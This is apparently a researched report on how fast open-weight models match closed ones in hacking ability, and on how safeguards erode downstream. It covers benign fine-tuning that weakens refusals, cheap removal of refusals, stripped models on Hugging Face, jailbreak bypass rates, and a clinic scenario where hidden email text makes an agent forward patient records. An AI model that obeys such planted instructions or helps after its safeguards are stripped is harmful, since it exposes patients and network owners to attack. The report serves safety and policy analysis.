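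Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, it matched Claude Mythos 5, a leading closed model from June, on three new and better-defended test networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, adds that one of these networks had antivirus software on every machine and that a successful attack cost about $42. In July AISI had declined to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April, but by November at least one apparently had.

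The research group Epoch AI estimates a somewhat longer lag than AISI does. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described the result in *The Epoch Brief* as a comparison with closed models of "6-7 months ago". If those months are counted back from late October, the lag when GLM-5.3 came out in August was about two months shorter, and the Epoch and AISI estimates nearly agree.

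| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Closed model matched | Approximate lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | not named | 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber, combined | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months | AISI |
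| GLM-5.3 | Cyber, combined | not named | 6 to 7 months, perhaps counted from October | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 months | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 months to release, 5 to open weights | AISI |

These figures could be too high or too low. AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter. But every count starts when a closed model became public, which leaves out the time its developer had the capability before release. AISI also warns against applying its cyber figures to other dangers. Researchers have measured the lag much less in biology, where a mistake could be far worse.

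### Safeguards at similar capability

A short capability lag would matter less if followers' models had protections like the leaders'. SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored the companies' safety frameworks, tested for such protections by giving GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in dual-use biology, which could serve either medicine or weapons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

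Whether GLM-5.2 refused to help with hacking depended on the kind of request. CAISI gave it 30 single questions that stated a malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting past refusals. It refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks but stated no bad intent. Z.ai had evidently trained the model to turn down requests that sound criminal, but a competent attacker has little reason to phrase a request that way.

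CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. GLM-5.2 was also better than other open-weight models at resisting hijacking, in which hidden text in an email or document takes control of an agent. A follower's safeguards can therefore be decent in one respect and nearly absent in another.

Refusal is also only one safeguard. Z.ai can filter and monitor use of its own hosted service, but CAISI tested a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, which had neither protection. Closed models can be bypassed too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that these worked across many kinds of request. But because xAI and Google host their models, they can repair them after such a discovery.

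A high refusal rate can also hinder defenders, because much of the work of defending a network looks like attacking it. A model that refuses every offensive task refuses people testing their own systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. SaferAI's benchmark measures what a model will do, so a model could score perfectly on it and still be useless to security staff.

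Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is a better test of whether followers are catching up on safeguards, because the company delayed releasing the weights over cyber risk. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that a two-week delay was planned for safety evaluation and security hardening. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but their result is in line with what CAISI and SaferAI found in the previous version.

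Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it published the weights. AISI still found the model level with Claude Mythos 5, and Faisal reports that the model refused no task. It might have been more dangerous with that data, but nobody outside Moonshot has a version trained on it for comparison.

The evidence from hacking supports the premise that capability spreads faster than safety. Anthropic announced the restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Four or five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similarly able to build complete attacks, and it came with no comparable safeguard.

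### Why capabilities spread

Training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year, as chips improve and developers find more efficient methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) separate two effects of this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Suppose that training a model with a dangerous capability costs $100 million, and that the cost halves each year. The access effect is that after three years, a follower with $12.5 million can afford to train one. The performance effect is that a leader still spending $100 million by then gets a model that would originally have cost $800 million and is well past the old level.

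On this account, followers may never be the first to have the most dangerous capability. The largest spenders would usually encounter each new danger first, and could test for it and warn others before it spread. That depends on the leaders continuing to outspend everyone else and on extra spending still buying extra ability. Even then, older capabilities could remain dangerous. A model that can break into a hospital's network can still do so when a stronger model exists elsewhere, unless somebody has used the stronger model to protect the hospital. Knowing who reaches a capability first therefore doesn't tell us how much of the total risk comes from followers.

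Followers also save money by learning from others. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 with a paper, open to any competitor, on how it had trained the model. Some of the methods improve an existing model. According to eWeek, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and credits all the gains to further training, so it did not have to repeat pre-training.

Another method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has made a similar accusation against Moonshot, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that Kimi K3's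 weak cyber results support it. They could, because a model trained on the outputs of a public model that refuses hacking tasks would see few examples of hacking. But K3.1 Pro's much stronger results three months later would then need another explanation. Both accusations remain unproven.

Once a follower publishes its model's weights, everybody downstream can have the same capabilities almost immediately. A modifier or a criminal needs only the hardware to run the model, or the money to rent it, and open models are cheap to run. AISI estimated that, at the developers' list prices, a full-length attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. So even when open models gain a capability a few months after the leaders, their lower prices can put it within reach of people who could not have afforded it before.

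### What a few months allow

A lag of four to seven months is enough for defenders with early access to do useful work. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and Fasano and colleagues report that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Governments can also use the lag to forecast capabilities. When AISI tests a closed model in spring, it learns roughly what a freely downloadable model will be able to do by autumn.

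The lag before open models match closed ones is much too short for passing most laws or for training security staff at thousands of organisations. Governments can try to lengthen it, for instance by restricting chip sales, but open models keep getting more dangerous in the meantime. Between July and December the lag barely changed, while the best open models went from matching a closed model from February to matching one from June.

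Attackers may still be able to exploit a flaw that defenders find in time. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 used the fixes to work out how to attack six recent versions of the browser, with about $1,000 of computing. Mozilla at least delivers updates to every Firefox user. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. A hospital that takes a year to replace vulnerable equipment would still be exposed months after attackers had caught up.

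## How safeguards are lost after a model leaves its developer

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with weak safeguards. Other developers release models that refuse most harmful requests, but people downstream can weaken those refusals by accident or remove them on purpose. Whether the loss was accidental or deliberate matters because a tool that repairs refusals helps only someone who wants them back.

Many people use models that someone has changed since release. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models made by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example requests and answers, accounted for 21% of downloads on Hugging Face. Models that had been changed at least twice accounted for 7%. A person relying on the original developer's tests may therefore be using a model that has been changed several times since those tests.

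### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, even when the training data is harmless. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its API. They used GPT-4 to score the harmfulness of each model's answers to 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples chosen to remove its safeguards cost less than $0.20 and made it follow nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, also made both models less safe, but to a lesser extent.

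Harmless data can weaken a model's refusals because fine-tuning optimises the model only on the firm's own examples. Each example pairs a request u with an answer a, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to minimise −Σ log p(a | u), where p(a | u) is the probability that the model assigns to the example answer. If none of the examples contains a harmful request, refusing such requests doesn't improve the score, and refusals can fade without any sign of trouble during training. If the examples are everyday instructions, each one also pushes the model towards starting to help at once.

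Newer models have the same weakness. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* reports tests of 138 versions of eight chat models, fine-tuned using five harmless datasets. In 84 of the versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B originally refused to explain how to rob a bank, but after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it offered a numbered plan. The worst result in the main experiment was a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, up from 24.3% before fine-tuning. Most of the versions were made with a method that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. When the researchers instead updated all the weights of two models, those models complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

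Qi and colleagues had suggested that a model might forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful might conflict with its training to be harmless. To test for forgetting, the later researchers fitted a probe to each original model. The probe is a simple formula that uses the model's internal activity to sort harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the probe unchanged to every fine-tuned version and measured how well it separated the two kinds of request, using d′, the difference between the two average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

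At the last word of the request, the probe worked about as well in all 138 versions as in the originals, even in versions that complied with most harmful requests. But just before the model begins its answer, versions with weakened refusals typically kept only 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in versions that still refused. Fine-tuning seems to leave the information about harm in place and weaken whatever turns it into a refusal. This may be why Seth and colleagues could restore many refusals in four seconds, since the repair would not have to teach the model what is harmful. However, a probe only shows that information is present, and the model may not use it the way the probe does.

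Even short fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance typically rose by 22 points, and 9 of those points came within the first 200 examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which only 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety. It also notes that toxicity detectors will pass such examples because they contain nothing toxic. A company that hosts fine-tuning can therefore screen customers' data for harmful material and still return a less safe model.

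### When results disagree

Narrow training tasks mostly leave refusals intact, but they sometimes weaken them. In the experiment with 138 versions, Llama-3.1-8B kept its refusals after training on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the same model on the same dataset made it substantially less safe. The two experiments may have differed in their training settings or tests, and small differences seem to matter. Training on GSM8K also raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in another model, OLMo-2-13B. Firms therefore still have to test a model after fine-tuning it, even when the training data looks harmless.

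The average loss of safeguards can be modest. *SafeGene* (2026) finds that, across five model families and four ordinary tasks, attacks succeeded 40% of the time after fine-tuning, up from 32% before. The 32% rate means the original models were not very safe either.

The effect of fine-tuning on safety varies considerably among medical models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, found that medical fine-tuning lowered the safety score of Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of the larger Qwen3-32B by more, from 6.40 to 4.85. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* compared 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts and found fewer safety violations in seven of the medical models, so on that test medical specialisation was about as likely to help as to harm. Of two versions of Google's MedGemma,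 the smaller was less safe than its counterpart and the larger was safer.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how safety is measured. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuned models sometimes respond to safety tests with incoherent text, which automated judges score unreliably. Using a different benchmark or judge could change the conclusion about whether fine-tuning had done harm. The study of 138 versions is less affected by this problem than most, because it counted incoherent answers separately and used two judges, who agreed on 98.7% of the answers from its main method. Bad scoring is unlikely to explain the whole effect, but a single figure for the safety lost in fine-tuning would mean little.

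Chae and colleagues propose that developers attach a safety card to each open model, stating that the safety results apply only to that release and that anyone who fine-tunes the model must test it again. This would at least warn the medical software firm that it could not rely on the original results.

### Tools, permissions and memory

A deployer can also lose protection without changing the weights. Qi and colleagues measured different levels of safety in the same model before any fine-tuning, and attributed them to different system prompts, the standing instructions a deployer writes for a model. Customers write their own system prompts, which may differ from those the developer used in testing.

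Giving a model tools also creates risks that its refusal training may not cover. Suppose a clinic gives a hosted model access to its email, patient records and calendar so that it can arrange appointments. A stranger sends an email with hidden text telling the model to forward a patient's record. The clinic allows the model to read email, look up records and send messages, and nothing in the request sounds criminal, so the model's training to refuse criminal requests may never come into play. GLM-5.2 had a similar weakness in CAISI's hacking tests, where it refused only requests that stated a malicious purpose.

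Permissions determine how much damage a mistake does. If the model can only draft messages, a member of staff might notice the patient's record before it leaves the clinic, but if the model can also send them, nobody may look until afterwards. Memory can also make the damage last. An agent that saves notes between sessions might store the stranger's instruction and follow it a week later, when the email is no longer in view. A test that starts each conversation with empty memory would miss this.

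The original developer can't test every configuration in advance. Ten optional tools already allow 1,024 combinations, before customers add their own tools or decide who may use them. Perplexity's browser agent, which could be made to follow instructions in a malicious web page, shows that the danger is real. There is much less evidence on how often ordinary deployers run into this problem than on lost refusals.

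### What downstream developers check

Developers who build on other people's models do worry about safety. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 of them, surveyed another 86 practitioners and compared their concerns with 874 reported AI incidents. One interviewee said the most important safety issue was connecting a model to a system that outside users can reach, because those users may trick the model or try to steal data.

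Most of the developers knew about the risks in general. When asked about safety, they mentioned made-up answers, leaks of private data, bias and unreliability. These are sensible worries, but a developer could test for all of them without finding out whether the model had become more willing to help with a crime. The interviewers steered people away from remote dangers such as superintelligence, which may have narrowed the list somewhat, but the loss of refusals is not a remote danger.

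The developers' response to the risks was less impressive. They monitored their systems, added technical safeguards, kept documentation and consulted experts, but not systematically, and some did far more than others. They were weakest at the start of a project, when they prepared and chose a model. A poor choice is hard to make up for later. For example, a firm that picks a model with fragile refusals may spend the rest of the project trying to repair them.

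The main difficulty they described was a lack of concrete policy and guidance at every stage of development. They also lacked standard benchmarks, good methods for monitoring a system in use, and adequate documentation from the models' developers. Gao and colleagues recommend a practical checklist that researchers and policymakers would keep up to date.

These developers may well be better prepared than most. Nine of the 16 interviewees listed a PhD as their degree, and people who volunteer for an hour's interview about AI failures are presumably more interested in the subject than those who don't. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* says that most well-intentioned developers who fine-tune a model are probably unaware that it has become less safe. Nobody seems to have surveyed them on that point, but the weak early checks that Gao and colleagues found make it plausible.

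### Removing safeguards on purpose

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its trained refusals, usually at little cost. Casper and colleagues say tamper-resistance methods can at best make removal expensive.

Removing safeguards also takes less skill than it used to. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) surveys models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. For most of that time, people needed a working knowledge of how models process text to remove safeguards. In November 2025 a free tool automated the job. The number of models newly stripped of safeguards rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and the number of people or groups making them grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

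A model whose safeguards have been removed can refuse almost nothing. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that when Anthropic's researchers removed the restrictions from GLM-5.3, it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. The maker of a stripped version on Hugging Face says this version still refuses 7.5% of such requests.

How much the loss of safeguards matters depends on what the model can do. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) estimate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy on questions related to weapons or hacking by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. A hypothetical model with 70% accuracy that complies with 10% of dangerous requests would score 0.07. If someone removed its refusals and compliance rose to 95%, it would score about 0.67.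 They call the difference, about 0.60, the safety gap.

This gap grew with model size in both families tested, Llama 3 (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion). Larger models know more, so removing their refusals exposes more. If this trend continues, removable safeguards will become a bigger problem as open models improve, even if they get no easier to remove. However, the accuracy scores come from multiple-choice questions, and picking the right answer is much easier than carrying out an attack.

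Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, included two models stripped of their safeguards in the 2026 pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. Across all 27 models in the pilot, 57% of answers were full refusals, and another 15% gave the content after a warning. Compliance rose from 17% when testers stated a wish to do harm to 42% when they said the request was for research. Intact safeguards stopped many requests, but a user could often get past them by lying about the purpose, without changing the model. The testers asked each question only once and did not try again after a refusal, so a persistent user would probably have obtained more help.

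### Availability, use and harm

It is easy to show that stripped models are available. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker. Other counts differ because they measure different things:

| Source | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Stokel-Walker | More than 6,500 | Models with tags for removed safeguards, July 2026 |
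| 10a Labs | 12,360 | 3,471 original stripped models, plus compressed copies, merged models and harmful datasets |

In the 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said that a simple search of the site returned about 7,000 such models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models, but its definition includes models that never had safeguards. The most popular of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had over 19 million downloads and no safeguards to remove. Comparing these figures from year to year would reveal very little about growth. The monthly figures from 10a Labs are better for that, although an AI model sorted the entries and no human checked them.

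How people use models with their safeguards removed is harder to establish. A download may come from a criminal, a security tester, an automated system or a novelist whose plot involves poison. The developer of the free removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Some people have legitimate reasons to want a model like this, such as defending a network.

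Applications are better evidence of use than downloads are. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that use or recommend stripped models. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, for example because they were meant for fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve good or bad ends, and many were general chatbots. The projects averaged about seven stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, so most probably have few users. Lin and colleagues also found 52 applications on the open web and 32 listings on three underground forums. One of the web applications reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Criminals do use these models, but the number of models is a poor guide to how many criminals use them.

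The harm is clearest with images. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, which explains that people who make synthetic child sexual abuse material prefer open models because they can run them offline on their own devices, where hardly anyone can moderate or detect the content.

Some tools never had safeguards to remove. In *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, Stan (2026) reports that AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, tested the nine most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face. Seven of them undressed a woman in an image in response to a plain request, which Gemini and ChatGPT refuse. Only 3% of the tools it audited had any moderation.

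*Monet* (2026) counts 23,947 open image models tailored for harmful services on eight sites. They average about 8,800 downloads each, or roughly 210 million in total. The count covers a wide range of harms and includes models for drawing copyrighted cartoon characters, so it is not a measure of abuse.

For language models, the link between use and harm is much less certain. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an assistant, linked to over 70 deaths. The total covers AI of every kind, including at least 11 tools, so although it shows serious misuse of AI in general, it is weak evidence about stripped models in particular. Investigators may also miss cases, because a person running a stripped model at home leaves no record with a provider.

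### One model in two pairs of hands

Suppose a developer hosts a model and publishes its weights. A firm that sells software to clinics downloads the model and fine-tunes it on conversations between patients and doctors. A malicious user downloads the same model to remove its protections.

Dombrowski and colleagues distinguish between safeguards that limit what a model knows, those that train it to behave well, those that control its inputs and outputs, and those that restrict who can use it. Only the first two kinds are transferred with the model's weights.

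| Safeguard of the hosted model | Firm, after downloading | Firm, after fine-tuning | Malicious user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Lost unless the firm adds its own | Lost unless the firm adds its own | Lost |
| Monitoring for misuse | Lost unless the firm does it | Lost unless the firm does it | Lost |
| Customer checks and account closure | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Repair of a faulty model | Only if the firm installs the new version | Only if the firm also repeats its fine-tuning | Lost |
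| Trained refusals | Survive | Often weaker | Removable at low cost |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Survives | Probably survives | Survives until the user trains it back in |
| The developer's safety tests | Valid for the model alone | Out of date | Irrelevant |

The firm loses more safeguards by downloading the model than by fine-tuning it, though it may not notice either loss. It can restore some of them, because developers can publish filters alongside a model and the firm has no reason to switch them off. The firm can also fine-tune the model through the developer's API. Stanford HAI (2024) warned that this brings the risks of a closed model closer to those of an open one, because customers can weaken the model's refusals without seeing the weights. But the developer could still filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts.

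Knowledge the developer left out of the model is the only safeguard that is much of an obstacle to a malicious user, and its strength depends on how thoroughly the developer left that knowledge out. The user may not have to remove the model's refusals, because someone else may have already removed them and shared the result. 10a Labs found that others repackage each of these stripped models an average of 2.4 times, often in formats that run on an ordinary computer, so copies remain after the stripped model disappears.

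The firm could also unintentionally supply the malicious user with a model. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that someone who accidentally weakens a model's safeguards may then publish the model or offer it through an API. If the firm shared its medical model on Hugging Face, it would probably describe it as a medical model without mentioning weakened safeguards, so the model would not appear in any of the counts of stripped models. Someone looking for help with illegal drugs could still use it.

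## Whether the least careful actor sets the level of risk

Laggards can get capable models with weak safeguards or none. But for the argument to hold, the risk they create must also be large compared with the risk from the leaders, which depends partly on how actors' precautions combine. One careless actor can undo everyone else's work with some dangers, while one very careful actor can make up for many careless ones with others.

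### Weakest links and best shots

A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions to a public good can combine in different ways. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies this idea to computer security, using city walls as an illustration. If attackers will come over the lowest stretch of a wall, the city's safety depends on the builder who did the least (the weakest-link rule). If the wall's overall strength matters, everyone's work adds up (the sum rule). If the city has several walls and only the highest one counts, its safety depends on the best single effort (the best-shot rule).

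The rule affects how much care people take. Varian assumes that each actor gains v if the system works and gives up c for each unit of effort, so it adds effort until the likely gain from another unit falls below c. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful actor, because the extra effort doesn't make the system safer. Safety therefore gets no higher than the level that suits the actor with the lowest v/c. Under the other two rules, the actor with the highest v/c makes all the effort and the rest rely on it. AI companies that promise to pause only if their competitors do are behaving much as Varian would predict for a weakest-link danger.

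When the cost of safety differs between actors, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds safety very expensive. This is discouraging for AI, because thousands of people modify other developers' models. Varian also shows that courts have to set a standard of care for each party in such a system, because making one party pay for every failure isn't enough.

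Experiments are a little more encouraging. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people relied on others' contributions least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. But every participant in a public goods experiment benefits from the good, whereas an extortionist wants the hospital's network to fail.

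*Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats the weakest-link and best-shot rules as extremes, with milder "weaker-link" and "better-shot" cases between them. Most AI dangers seem to fall between the two extremes.

### Which rule fits which danger

The weakest-link rule comes closest to holding for engineered pathogens that spread easily, because one release anywhere may be enough to start a pandemic. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that outbreaks grow exponentially, so a single attack could reach the whole world before anyone had an effective defence. If 29 of 30 developers stop their models from helping an attacker, the attacker can still use the thirtieth developer's model.

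It is less clear that the attacker would need the help. *Who Should We Fear More* models a biological attack as a series of steps that the attacker must complete. Suppose that a state laboratory has a 90% chance of completing each step, an amateur has a 30% chance, and a thousand amateurs try for every laboratory that does. Laboratories would carry out about 59 times as many successful attacks as amateurs if an attack took ten steps, but amateurs would carry out about 37 times as many as laboratories if it took three. These numbers are invented, but the paper's model behaves the same way. Powerful actors are the likelier culprits when an attack takes many steps, and weak actors quickly overtake them as the number of steps falls. An AI model that took over some of the steps would therefore make careless developers matter more.

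Experts disagree about which of these situations we are in. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes most of the risk to the many poorly resourced people who might attack if the technology became widely available. almauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who think AI companies have focused on lone attackers and so neglected states and terrorist groups. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that it is hard to identify what now prevents such attacks, and even harder to know whether AI is weakening it.

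All three rules apply to cyberattacks. An attacker needs only one way into a network, so a careless supplier can undo a company's precautions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who broke into one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Across a country, the harm is closer to a sum, because a break-in at one hospital doesn't usually give access to the others. Finding flaws in widely used software is closer to the best-shot rule, since one discovery can protect everyone who installs the fix.

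Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it. If any such system could do irreversible damage, the least careful developer would set the level of risk. If only the most capable systems could, the few companies that have them would set the level of risk, and a careless developer behind them would start to matter once its models caught up. That might not take long, since the capability lag is months in the areas where anyone has measured it.

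The total harm from ordinary product failures is mostly the sum of separate incidents. When a chatbot gives one clinic's patients bad advice, patients elsewhere are no worse off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for stronger incentives to use them. If many firms don't use these methods, their failures could together do a great deal of harm, even if no single failure is serious.

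A very public failure could be an exception. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that one careless developer could devastate the industry, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged public trust in nuclear power. Competitors would suffer most of the harm, so each developer has a reason to take too little care.

### How often and how badly

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether one counts failures or harm. Suppose three leaders each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, and 30 followers each have a 3% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − 0.99³ × 0.97³⁰, or about 61%.

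| Case | Chance of at least one failure | Expected harm, all failures equally bad | Expected harm, leaders' failures 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 61.1% | 0.93 | 3.90 |
| Leaders halve their failure rate | 60.5% | 0.92 | 2.40 |
| Followers halve their failure rate | 38.3% | 0.48 | 3.45 |

If the goal is a year without failures, it is better to work on the followers. Halving the leaders' failure rate hardly changes the chance of at least one failure that year, while halving the followers' rate lowers it to about 38%. But suppose a follower's failure does one unit of harm and a leader's does 100. The expected harm is then 3 × 0.01 × 100 = 3 units from the leaders and 30 × 0.03 × 1 = 0.9 units from the followers, so it is better to work on the leaders. This holds whenever a leader's failure is more than 30 times as harmful as a follower's.

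Even when the followers account for most of the risk, no single one of them sets its level. Making one follower perfectly safe would lower the chance of a failure only from 61.1% to 59.9%. The followers matter in this example both because they are careless and because there are 30 of them.

Failures may also not be independent, because many followers and deployers might use the same open-weight model and share its flaws. If all 30 followers always failed in the same years, the chance of at least one failure would be only about 6%, but a bad year would bring 30 failures at once. The expected number of failures would be the same as if they were independent. Thirty failures at once would probably be much harder to respond to, though repairing the shared model could prevent them all.

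How much worse a leading developer's failure would be than another developer's depends on the type of danger. *AI Safety* (2024) argues that a failure does more damage the more powerful the system is, and compares AI developers to a rock climber whose chalk lets her climb higher before she falls. On this view, safety measures can be harmful because they postpone failure until the system is more powerful. That follows only if failure is inevitable. The claim that severity rises with capability is more plausible, at least for loss of control. It is weaker for a pathogen, which would spread just as fast whichever company's model had helped to make it.

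### A model of a leader and a follower

The example treats each developer's risk as fixed, but a leader that slows down gives its followers time to catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models this with two rival countries during a "takeoff period", when AI speeds up AI research. The period begins with a model that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader completes it in 18 months. The follower starts six months behind and at first gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader.

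Each country has a hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the country's best model, and Ḟ is how fast that capability is rising. The term h(F) is the danger of using such a model, and k(F) × Ḟ is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. S is the country's stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers by the same proportion.

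A year of the leader's safety research adds about 1.03 to S and so multiplies the hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. Gan assumes that the follower learns half as fast, so a year of its research multiplies the hazard by only about 0.60. At the same capability and speed, the follower would be about 1.7 times as dangerous as the leader after one year and 2.8 times as dangerous after two.

Gan uses the model to test rules that only the leader follows. One slows the leader whenever its monthly risk would exceed a set limit. Another makes the leader do its research with models that are some months old.

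| Leader's policy | Catastrophe risk if there were no follower | Global risk | Part from the leader | Part from the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 65% | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Research with older models | 68% | 87% | 51% | 36% |

Both rules make the leader safer but the world more dangerous, because they slow the leader down in the second half of the capability range, where Gan puts three quarters of the hazard. A leader at full speed crosses that half in about three months. The rules make this take longer, and meanwhile the follower, which has no such limits and less safety knowledge, catches up and runs equally powerful models. At full speed the leader would have finished before the follower got that far, and in Gan's main version of the model, the takeoff period and its danger end for both countries when the first one finishes.

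This is an argument against badly timed restraint more than against restraint in general. If the leader pauses for 12 months at the start and puts its research computing into safety, the global risk falls from 80% to 29%. If it instead uses 5% of its computing power for research and 25% for safety throughout, the risk falls to 41%. The leader can also slow down too much. When it cuts research to 0.85% of its computing power, barely enough to stay ahead, the global risk is 67%, of which 4 points come from the leader and 64 from the follower (figures are rounded).

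Sharing safety research reduces risk most when the leader has taken time to do that research. Gan tests this in a version of the model where the follower keeps going after the leader finishes. If the leader pauses for 12 months, the global risk is 94% without sharing and 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. In a full-speed race, the same sharing lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%, because the leader has made much less safety progress to share.

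Rivals could also write safety research into an agreement. In Gan's example, two countries have reason to keep a voluntary pause for about 19 months, after which growing computing power makes secret cheating too quick and monitoring too expensive. If both commit to the same safety research, the period rises to about 25 months. Gan assumes that safety knowledge doesn't speed up the follower's progress, but some safety methods also make models more useful, so sharing them might help the follower catch up.

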